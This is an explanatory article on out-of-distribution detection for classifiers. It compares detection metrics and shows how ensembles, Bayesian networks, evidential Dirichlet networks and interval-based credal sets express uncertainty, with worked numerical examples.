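# Out-of-distribution detection with confidence intervals and probability distributions over model predictions

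## Outliers, detectors and the ways a model can express confidence

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model receives an input from a different probability distribution than its training data. Such an input is also called an outlier, while an input from the same distribution is in-distribution (ID). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the term to 2017 and gives the example of a user uploading a selfie to a classifier for photographs of food. The classifier can choose only among food categories, so it assigns the selfie to one of them unless a detector catches it first. Many detectors try to catch such inputs by measuring the uncertainty in the model's output, which the model can express as an interval or as a probability distribution over possible predictions.

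### What counts as an outlier

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on where it came from, not on how unusual it looks. A hairless cat is rare among pet photographs, but it is in-distribution if the training data came from the same collection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to separate OOD detection from the older task of anomaly detection, which can flag points from sparse regions of an unchanged distribution. A different distribution can also produce an input that the training distribution might just as well have produced, and no detector can tell which of the two such an input came from.

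For a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits, a cartoon of a cat is an outlier through covariate shift. The inputs look different, so P(X) changes, but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. A photograph of an aeroplane is an outlier through semantic shift because it belongs to a class absent from the training data. The classifier may well label the cartoon correctly, but none of its three labels is correct for the aeroplane.

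For this reason most research on OOD detection targets semantic shift. Developers usually want a model to cope with covariate shift rather than refuse the input, though Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be right to refuse anything unfamiliar. Tests of detectors often mix the two kinds of shift. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, point out that scene photographs from the Places dataset differ from ImageNet's object photographs in both ways. They built separate tests, one with new classes from a larger version of ImageNet and one with altered images of the familiar classes.

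### Scores, thresholds and errors

A standard detector uses a function s to give each input x an OOD score, and flags x as an outlier when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*). One simple score is 1 minus the highest class probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest class probability as a baseline in 2016, and Li and colleagues still count it among the most competitive methods.

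Suppose four in-distribution photographs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, and three outliers score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector flags one of the four in-distribution photographs, a false-alarm rate of 25%. It flags two of the three outliers, a detection rate of 67% and a miss rate of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags every outlier but doubles the false-alarm rate to 50%.

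The usual summary metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. In the example, the outlier scores higher in nine of the twelve such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC describes the whole ranking, it doesn't show how many errors a detector will make at the one threshold in use.

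Papers therefore often also report FPR@95 (or FPR@TPR95), the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs a paper treats as positive. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. This is the miss rate for outliers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Novello and colleagues and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, treat outliers as positive, so their FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

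Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers which cite one another switch between the two readings of FPR@95 without saying so. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines the metric as the share of outliers taken for in-distribution inputs, then links it to "false alarms". The two readings can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose nine outliers in ten score above every in-distribution input, and the scores of the remaining tenth follow the same distribution as in-distribution scores, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. On the first reading, the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so the detector misses 95% of the remaining tenth and FPR@95 is 9.5%. On the second, the detector must catch 95% of all outliers, including half of the remaining tenth, so the threshold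 falls at the median in-distribution score and FPR@95 is 50%.

### Three ways to express confidence in a class

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Rudner and Toner (2024) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the model therefore has no way to express "none of the above". In their example, a model that reads handwritten zip codes must divide its probability among the ten digits even when the mark on the page is a squashed bug.

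Suppose the pet classifier gives a photograph the probability vector 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for rabbit. This vector doesn't show how firmly the training data support those numbers. To find out, a developer can train several models for the same task (an ensemble) or draw models from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over models given the data. Three such models might give the differing predictions in the last row of the table, which average to the original vector.

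| Form | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability vector | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Interval for each class probability | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Distribution over vectors: three vectors, each with weight 1/3 | 0.80; 0.60; 0.40 | 0.15; 0.30; 0.45 | 0.05; 0.10; 0.15 |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these two constructions in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They give each model's vector equal weight to form a distribution over vectors, or second-order distribution. They form the probability intervals from the lowest and highest values that any model assigns to each class. The intervals define a credal set, a convex set of probability vectors with no weights among them. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) acknowledge that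 a set is in a sense weaker information than a distribution, since it only separates possible candidates from excluded ones. They also consider this an advantage, because a set does not require weights that the evidence does not supply.

A single vector of predicted probabilities doesn't show how much is known about those probabilities. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this by comparing a coin that is certainly fair with a coin of entirely unknown bias. If θ is the chance of heads, the fair coin has all its probability on θ = 1/2, while for the unknown coin a Bayesian might spread the probability evenly over every θ from 0 to 1. The predicted probability of heads is the average of θ, which is 1/2 for the fair coin and ∫₀¹ θ dθ = 1/2 for the unknown one, so a model that outputs only predicted probabilities gives (1/2, 1/2)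 for both.

The two coins call for different forecasts over a long run of tosses. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* takes an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If heads has probability 1/2 and the tosses are independent, a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. That forecast is too confident for an unknown coin. The even spread over θ makes every count from zero to a million equally likely, so the same range has a probability of only about 0.4%. The interval form makes a weaker claim. It allows any θ from 0 to 1, so the probability of the range could be anything from 0 to more than 0.999.

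Whether doubt comes from chance or from lack of knowledge matters for an outlier detector, because its purpose is to trigger a refusal to decide. Bayesians often reply that the source of the doubt is irrelevant to someone who must decide now. They are right about a bet on a single toss, because a coin known to be fair and one of unknown bias offer the same odds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman answer that many systems can decline to decide, or gather more information first.

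### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

Statisticians use the word "interval" for different kinds of claims. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. A 95% confidence interval for its bias (its probability of landing heads) runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. The bias is a fixed, unknown number, and the 95% describes the method. If someone repeated the experiment many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true bias. The 95% is not the probability that the bias lies in this particular interval.

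A credible interval does make that kind of statement. It requires a prior, a distribution over possible biases that the analyst chooses before seeing the tosses. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. With a flat prior, it runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. The two intervals are nearly the same because a hundred tosses outweigh a flat prior, but after three tosses they could differ a good deal.

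A prediction interval is a range for an outcome, such as the number of heads in the next 100 tosses. Here it runs from about 46 to 73, because it includes both the randomness of the new tosses and the uncertainty about the coin's bias. After 10,000 tosses with the same share of heads, the confidence interval for the bias would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61. The prediction interval would narrow only to about 50 to 70, and more tosses would barely narrow it further. Rudner and Toner give the example of a forecast range that has a 95% chance of containing the day's maximum temperature. An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value.

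The range of 0.40 to 0.80 for "cat" in the table is an interval for a probability, not for an outcome, so it is not a prediction interval. Whether it is a confidence interval depends on how it was obtained. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) starts from all models that fit the training data at least a chosen fraction as well as the best model does. Under regularity conditions and with enough data, these models form a confidence region for the true model, which gives bounds on each class probability. Nobody can compute those bounds exactly for neural networks. The lowest and highest values from three trained models form an interval that looks the same but lacks this statistical justification.

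All of these intervals assume that the coin stays the same. If someone swaps it between tosses, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine, the earlier tosses provide little evidence about the new coin. Similarly, a model's training data can provide little evidence about an outlier.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The prediction interval for the coin was wide because of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the true relation between input and output, which more data could improve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili and is asked whether it means "head" or "tail" may give each answer probability 1/2, as for a coin toss, but could remove the uncertainty by checking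 a dictionary. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that a single probability vector can express only aleatoric uncertainty, because using one treats the relation between input and label as known.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model observes. Cats and rabbits may overlap in body weight, so a model that sees only weight will inevitably make some errors. Adding ear length removes much of this seemingly irreducible uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, therefore describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only as long as the problem keeps its original form.

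The definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data could reduce also needs a qualification for outliers, because the data may have to come from outside the training distribution. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem in which every training input has X = 0 and its label is a fair coin flip. At X = 1, the label equals a hidden bit that the training data contain no information about. A model's uncertainty about the label at X = 1 should stay at one bit however many examples with X = 0 it is trained on, but a single labelled example with X = 1 removes it. X = 1 is an outlier for this model, and the uncertainty there is epistemic even though more in-distribution data cannot reduce it.

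Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose only two models remain plausible, one certain of "cat" and the other certain of "dog". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it measures disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it measures how many models remain plausible. *Position* (2025), a critical review of such definitions, uses a similar case to show that the concept has no agreed meaning. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two-way split itself is at fault because it has too few categories for the quantities researchers want to discuss. A claim that "epistemic uncertainty detects outliers" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

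Once the measure is specified, the claim can be tested. Intervals and distributions each yield a score, and experiments can show which score more reliably ranks outliers above in-distribution inputs. However, a detector that ranks known outliers well may not do so for new ones. The other question is therefore what anyone can guarantee in advance about a detector's false alarms and misses, and what assumptions about the data the guarantee requires.

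## Probability distributions over predictions

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probability vectors, such as the three equally weighted vectors for the pet photograph. Developers obtain one by training or sampling several models, or by training a single network to output the distribution directly. The distribution's spread means different things in the two cases, which affects any OOD score computed from it.

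### Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior p(θ) over the network's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Given training data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D),

where p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with parameters θ assigns to the observed labels. Each setting of θ produces exactly one probability vector for a new input, so a distribution over θ produces a distribution over vectors. In practice a developer draws M settings from the posterior and runs the network once with each. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting vectors p₁, …, p_M all get equal weight. Settings with a high posterior probability still count for more, because they turn up more often among the draws. The average of the vectors, p̄, serves as the prediction.

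Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, because p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the parameters. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest match it can find in a simpler family, often an independent Gaussian for each parameter. Independent Gaussians can't represent correlations between parameters. The Laplace approximation trains a network in the ordinary way and centres a Gaussian on the resulting weights. Minimizing log loss with a penalty on large weights amounts to searching for a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. The Laplace Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss and narrow where the loss rises steeply. It describes only one peak, though a neural network's posterior usually has many.

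Dropout sampling takes even less compute. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction, so that each pass gives a slightly different vector. The method needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but the spread of these vectors depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

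To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains M networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights and treats them as equally weighted samples, without computing a posterior. Some researchers regard this as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, although the method has no explicit prior. Its main drawback is the compute needed to train and run M networks. Wang and colleagues list several variants (batch, masked and packed ensembles) that produce the M predictions within one model, with comparable results and less compute. Developers can also train each member on a different random part of the data. Disagreement between members then shows how much the prediction would have changed with a different training sample, whereas varying only the starting weights shows how much it depends on chance in training.

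### Turning disagreement into an OOD score

An OOD score has to reduce the M vectors to one number. Wang and colleagues compare three such measures. The first uses entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

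H(p̄) is usually interpreted as total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between the two, which is the mutual information, as epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is also the expected reduction in log loss from learning which member is right.

Label-wise variance applies the same subtraction to p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The result simplifies to the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes:

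LWV = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ,ₖ − p̄ₖ)².

Because it has a separate term for each class, it also shows which classes the members disagree about.

The third measure is the Wasserstein distance from the ensemble to the nearest single prediction q:

WD = min over q of (1/M) Σₘ ½ Σₖ |pₘ,ₖ − qₖ|.

With two classes, the best q is the median of the members' probabilities, and the measure is their average distance from it.

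Suppose five ensemble members give class 1 the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so total entropy is 1 bit. The members at 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of about 0.47 bits and the other three have 1 bit each, for a mean of about 0.79 bits. Mutual information is the difference between total entropy and this mean, about 0.21 bits. The variance of the class 1 probability is (0.16 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.16)/5 = 0.064. Class 2 has the same variance, so label-wise variance is 0.128. The median is 0.5, and the average distance from it is (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.4)/5 = 0.16. The table compares this ensemble with four others.

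| Probabilities for class 1 | Total entropy (bits) | Mean entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.128 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
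| 0, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The first two ensembles have the same total entropy, but all three disagreement measures separate them because the members of the second agree completely. The first and third ensembles have the same Wasserstein distance, but the first has twice the label-wise variance because squaring weights outlying members more heavily. The last two ensembles each contain two members that differ by 0.10. Label-wise variance and Wasserstein distance are the same for both, but mutual information is about seven times larger for the pair near zero. One member of that pair assigns class 1 zero probability and the other does not, a difference that log loss penalises heavily. A detector based on mutual information is therefore especially sensitive to disagreement about whether a class is possible.

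None of the three measures detects an error that all members share. If every member gives an outlier 0.99 for the same wrong class, all three scores are zero. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses earlier work that makes this criticism in general terms. Part of a model's error varies between training runs, but another part, the bias, does not, and measures of spread capture only the part that varies.

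### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard distribution over probability vectors. For K classes it has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K, whose sum is α₀. The mean probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, and a larger α₀ concentrates the distribution around the mean. For the pet classifier, the parameters (6, 3, 1) and (60, 30, 10) both give mean probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for rabbit. The standard deviation of the cat probability is about 0.15 with the first set of parameters and 0.05 with the second.

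Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one network to output these parameters. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which the network converts its raw score for each class into a positive number, the "evidence" eₖ, and sets αₖ = eₖ + 1. With no evidence, every αₖ is 1 and the distribution is flat over all probability vectors. A common OOD score is K/α₀, or "vacuity", which is 1 in that case. It is 0.3 for the parameters (6, 3, 1) and 0.03 for (60, 30, 10). According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), advocates expect the network to output high evidence for the correct class on familiar inputs and high vacuity on outliers. The method also takes little compute, since it needs only one network and one pass per input.

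The difficulty is in the training, because the data contain labels and no evidence values. A typical loss for a predicted distribution Q and an observed label y is

L(Q, y) = E_{p∼Q}[ℓ(p, y)] + λ KL(Q ‖ Q₀).

The first term is an ordinary loss ℓ averaged over Q. The second penalises Q for its distance from the flat distribution Q₀, with a strength λ that the developer chooses.

Without the penalty, minimising the loss can make the network falsely certain. If ℓ is squared error, the first term equals the squared error of the average prediction plus Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ)/(α₀ + 1). For the pet classifier, this extra term is 0.049 with the parameters (6, 3, 1) and 0.005 with (60, 30, 10), whatever the label. Training therefore pushes α₀ upwards even when the network has seen very few examples. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and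 colleagues, 2024) proves that for a sufficiently flexible network and any convex ℓ, a distribution collapsed onto a single vector minimises this loss. Other methods apply ℓ to the average prediction, so the two sets of parameters have the same loss and the labels do not determine α₀.

The penalty prevents the collapse, but Jürgens and colleagues show that it works like a fixed budget of uncertainty that the network distributes over the training inputs. The choice of λ sets the size of this budget, which need not match how much is still unknown given the data.

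### Why labels cannot train a truthful second-order distribution

A better loss might solve the problem. Good losses exist for ordinary predictions. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has a lower expected log loss than any other forecast. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. The Brier score, the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the outcome coded as zeros and ones, is also strictly proper.

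Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss does the same for second-order distributions. Suppose a learner's actual belief is Q and it reports R. Its expected loss is

E_{p∼Q} E_{Y∼p}[L(R, Y)] = Σₖ p̄ₖ L(R, k),

where p̄ is the average of Q. The right-hand side depends on Q only through that average.

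The beliefs about the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias differ, but both give heads an average probability of 1/2. For any report R, the expected loss is therefore ½L(R, heads) + ½L(R, tails) under either belief. A report that is best for one coin is also best for the other, so no choice of L can make the truthful report the only best one in both cases, and no second-order loss on single labels can be strictly proper.

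The paper's theorem makes the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, a truthful report cannot even be guaranteed to tie for best. This appears too strong. With two classes, the Brier score of the average prediction meets the first set of conditions, and a truthful report always ties for best under it. The tie doesn't help in practice, because every other distribution with the same average also ties.

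Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss, which compares the learner's predicted distribution over probabilities directly with a label. They conclude that learning such a second-order distribution requires a Bayesian approach with a prior. A Bayesian posterior avoids the problem because its spread is derived from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, without a loss function to train it. The result is therefore only as good as the prior.

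### Replies and tests since 2024

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives what several popular evidential losses train a network to output. For a broad group of these losses, the ideal output for an input with true class probabilities η is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ. If the true probabilities for a pet photograph are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the target is (61, 31, 11) when λ is 0.01 and (7, 4, 2) when λ is 0.1. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but this target is the same for a thousand training photographs as for a million. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on increasingly large datasets, test accuracy rose while the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

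Jürgens and colleagues checked the spread against a reference in a simulation. They generated two-class data with a known relation between input and label, redrew the training set 100 times, and trained an ordinary network on each version. The variation among these networks measures how uncertain a prediction from one training set is. Evidential networks trained on the averaged loss without a penalty gave narrow bands instead, consistent with the predicted collapse.

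A detector may not need a distribution whose spread measures uncertainty accurately, because it only has to rank outliers above in-distribution inputs. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that a relative measure is enough for this. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, a 2026 paper on estimating relevance from users' clicks, similarly treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty.

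Shen and colleagues explain why the heuristic can work by comparing it with the energy score, an established OOD score for ordinary classifiers. The energy score is −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the raw score for class k. If an evidential network sets αₖ = exp(zₖ) + 1, then α₀ = Σₖ exp(zₖ) + K, so ranking inputs by low α₀ gives the same order as ranking them by high energy. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, detection improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller λ raises the target α₀ for familiar inputs, which can widen the gap to outliers, but λ is unrelated to how much the network has learned.

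The loss does not specify α₀ for outliers unless the training data include some. Prior Networks, an early variant, train on outliers with the flat distribution as the target. Posterior Networks instead estimate the density of training data around an input and output little evidence where the density is low. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from either training on outliers or estimating density.

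Hayta and colleagues defend a simpler version of the method, which trains with an ordinary loss on the Dirichlet's average. They show that the averaged loss differs from this one by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(α₀ + 1). On spoken commands, training with the ordinary loss gave comparable accuracy, and the networks were about as good at deciding which commands to leave unclassified. An ordinary softmax classifier is a special case, with αₖ = exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the raw score for class k. The weakness is that the ordinary loss doesn't determine α₀, since adding 1 to every raw score leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged but multiplies α₀ by about 2.7.

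Recent evidence on detection favours ensembles. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared methods on networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs of plants from iNaturalist and images of textures as outliers. A deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network, while two evidential methods were among the worst. Shen and colleagues had already combined the approaches by training several models on random subsets of the data, then training one network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches their spread. This distillation gave better detection than the standard evidential losses, especially on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and the reported uncertainty shrank with more data. The single network takes little compute to run, but the developer still has to train the ensemble first.

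Another solution is to collect several labels for each input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) interprets a second-order distribution as a claim about how the true class probabilities vary among all inputs that receive the same prediction. Two labels per input are enough to distinguish a fair coin, whose two tosses match half the time, from a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whose two tosses match two-thirds of the time. More labels allow a finer check. Some datasets have labels from many annotators, but other labels, such as a patient's health outcome, can be observed only once. The check also covers only the kind of inputs that someone has labelled, so passing it is no evidence about outliers.

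Hoarau proposes a test that needs only one label per input. It groups inputs by their predicted distribution and, within each group, compares the variance of that distribution with the average squared distance between the models' probabilities and the actual frequency of the label. The second quantity equals the first plus the squared error of the average prediction, so the two match whenever the average is right. The test can therefore detect averages that are wrong for widely spread predictions and right for narrow ones. It cannot show whether the spread is the right size, because a model would pass on fair coins whether it output a flat distribution for every coin or a single point at 1/2.

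### What the weights assume and what they add

Every second-order distribution depends on weights that the data do not fully determine. In a Bayesian network, the weights come partly from the prior, and it is hard to foresee how a prior over millions of parameters affects a particular prediction. In an ensemble, they come from the decision to weight each trained network equally. In the five-member example, three members give class 1 a probability of 0.5. If the developer had instead trained three networks and obtained 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the range of predictions would be the same, but mutual information would rise from 0.21 to 0.35 bits. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 bits would accept the input with the five-member ensemble and flag it with the three-member one.

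The weights do make it possible to average the members' predictions, which often improves the prediction. In the five-member example, the average prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit whichever class is correct. The members' losses average 1.29 bits, because the member that gave the correct class a probability of only 0.1 has a high loss. The log loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the members' log losses.

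The weights also express degrees of belief between "plausible" and "excluded". The five-member ensemble puts a weight of one-fifth on class 1 having a probability as low as 0.1. An operator might accept the prediction despite that much doubt, or refuse it if an error would do more harm.

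## Intervals and sets of class probabilities

A probability interval gives a lower bound lₖ and an upper bound uₖ for the probability of class k. Unlike a second-order distribution, it doesn't assign weights to the values between the bounds. The developer has to decide which values the interval includes, and only some methods for doing this widen the interval when the input is unfamiliar.

### From intervals to a credal set

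One interval per class defines a credal set:

K = {p : lₖ ≤ pₖ ≤ uₖ for every class k, and Σₖ pₖ = 1}.

Because the probabilities must sum to one, each interval limits the others. For the pet photograph, the intervals ran from 0.40 to 0.80 for cat, 0.15 to 0.45 for dog and 0.05 to 0.15 for rabbit. Raising the upper bound for cat to 0.90 would add no vectors to the set, since dog and rabbit take up at least 0.20 between them. A bound is "reachable" if some vector in the set attains it. *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) removes unreachable values by lowering each upper bound to min(uₖ, 1 − Σⱼ≠ₖ lⱼ) and raising each lower bound to max(lₖ, 1 − Σⱼ≠ₖ uⱼ).

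The set can contain vectors that no model predicted. The three models behind these intervals predicted (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.45, 0.15). Rabbit has a third of dog's probability in each prediction, and therefore in every weighted average of them. The intervals also allow (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), where rabbit has a ninth of dog's probability. The convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the three predictions, excludes that vector. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, use intervals because they make uncertainty easier to compute, but acknowledge that the sets are larger than necessary.

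### Ignorance without weights

Advocates of credal sets argue that complete ignorance about a class should be represented by the set of all probability vectors rather than the uniform vector. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) take this view in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) add in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* that, under a single distribution, low confidence in an event implies high confidence in its complement. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 must give "not a cat" 0.9. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 for "cat" gives both events a lower probability of 0.1, which expresses low confidence in both.

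A second-order distribution can also express such doubt, but only by assigning weights, and even equal weights are an assumption. If a coin has an unknown chance of heads θ, spreading the weight evenly over θ gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below 1/2. One could equally well spread the weight evenly over θ², the chance of two heads in a row, but then the probability that θ is below 1/2 is only 1/4. The set of all θ from 0 to 1 avoids this choice because it corresponds exactly to the set of all θ² from 0 to 1.

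The objection to using a set is that it doesn't show which of its members are more plausible. Suppose 99 of 100 models give cat a probability of 0.60 and one gives 0.10. The interval runs from 0.10 to 0.60, the same as if the models were split evenly between the two values. A distribution over the predictions distinguishes the two cases, because the variance is about 25 times larger for the even split.

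### The lowest and highest values in an ensemble

The simplest way to construct an interval for each class is to take the lowest and highest probabilities the ensemble predicts for it, as in the pet photograph example. Wang and colleagues chose this method because it works with any collection of predictions and needs little computation.

Adding a member can widen the intervals but never narrow them, because a new value can't raise the minimum or lower the maximum. If the members' probabilities for cat were independent and uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected width would be 0.4(M − 1)/(M + 1) for M members, or about 0.27 for five members and 0.36 for twenty. The extra width comes from drawing more models, not from greater uncertainty about the photograph. A threshold chosen for five members is therefore too low for twenty. One badly trained member can also set a bound by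 itself. Variance and mutual information, by contrast, can fall when a new member agrees with the average.

Ensembles can also give intervals that are too narrow. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues point out that ordinary training tends to bring all members close to the best-fitting model, so the ensemble leaves out models that fit the data almost as well. A narrow interval may then mean only that training keeps producing similar networks.

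### All models that fit nearly as well as the best

A more principled construction keeps every model whose relative likelihood is at least a chosen fraction α. The relative likelihood is the product of the probabilities a model assigns to the observed labels, divided by the same product for the best model.

For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the best-fitting bias is 0.6. A fair coin has a relative likelihood of about 0.13, so it remains plausible at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.15. The set contains biases from 0.48 to 0.71 at α = 0.05, and from just over 0.50 to 0.69 at α = 0.15. Raising α can only shrink the set, which *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) shows for models in general. A developer can therefore report several nested sets instead of one, which partly answers the objection that a set doesn't show how plausible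 each of its members is.

Löhr and colleagues (October 2026) use Wilks' theorem to treat these models as a confidence region. Under the theorem's regularity conditions, −2 times the logarithm of the true model's relative likelihood approaches a chi-squared distribution as data accumulate, with one degree of freedom for each free parameter. At α = 0.05, the region contains the true model with probability 98.6% for one free parameter, 95% for two and 18% for ten.

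The same α therefore gives a weaker guarantee for a larger model. Neural networks also violate the usual regularity conditions, because many different weight settings give identical predictions. For a network, α is better understood as a threshold for how well the model fits the data than as a confidence level.

For neural networks, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues approximate the set with a modified ensemble:

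1. They train a reference network and treat its likelihood as the highest possible.
2. They assign the other members different target values of relative likelihood, spaced between α and 1.
3. They add a large constant to one output of each new network, so that it starts out nearly certain of one class, and vary the class between members.
4. They stop training each member when it reaches its target, then take the lowest and highest probability for each class.

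The third step makes the set start wide and shrink as the networks learn. With ordinary starting weights, all members begin near the uniform vector, so the set is narrow at the start, when the networks have learned the least, and widens during training.

The result still depends on a small number of training runs, which can miss the most extreme predictions among plausible models. A lower α produces more varied members but widens the intervals for familiar inputs. In the experiments, outlier detection became worse as α fell.

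### Networks with interval weights

Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues proposed the CreINN, which replaces the ensemble with a single network whose weights are intervals. Training adjusts a centre and a radius for each weight, and interval arithmetic carries the ranges through the network. For example, multiplying a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 by an input between 1 and 2 gives a product between 0.4 and 1.2. The ranges can grow from layer to layer, so the method normalises their centres and radii along the way.

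The last layer produces a range of raw scores for each class. An ordinary softmax applied separately to the lowest and highest scores can give a lower bound above the upper bound. The researchers therefore use an "Interval SoftMax":

lₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(aₖ) + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(mⱼ)),

where aₖ is the lowest raw score for class k and mⱼ is the midpoint of the range for class j. The upper bound uses the highest score for class k instead.

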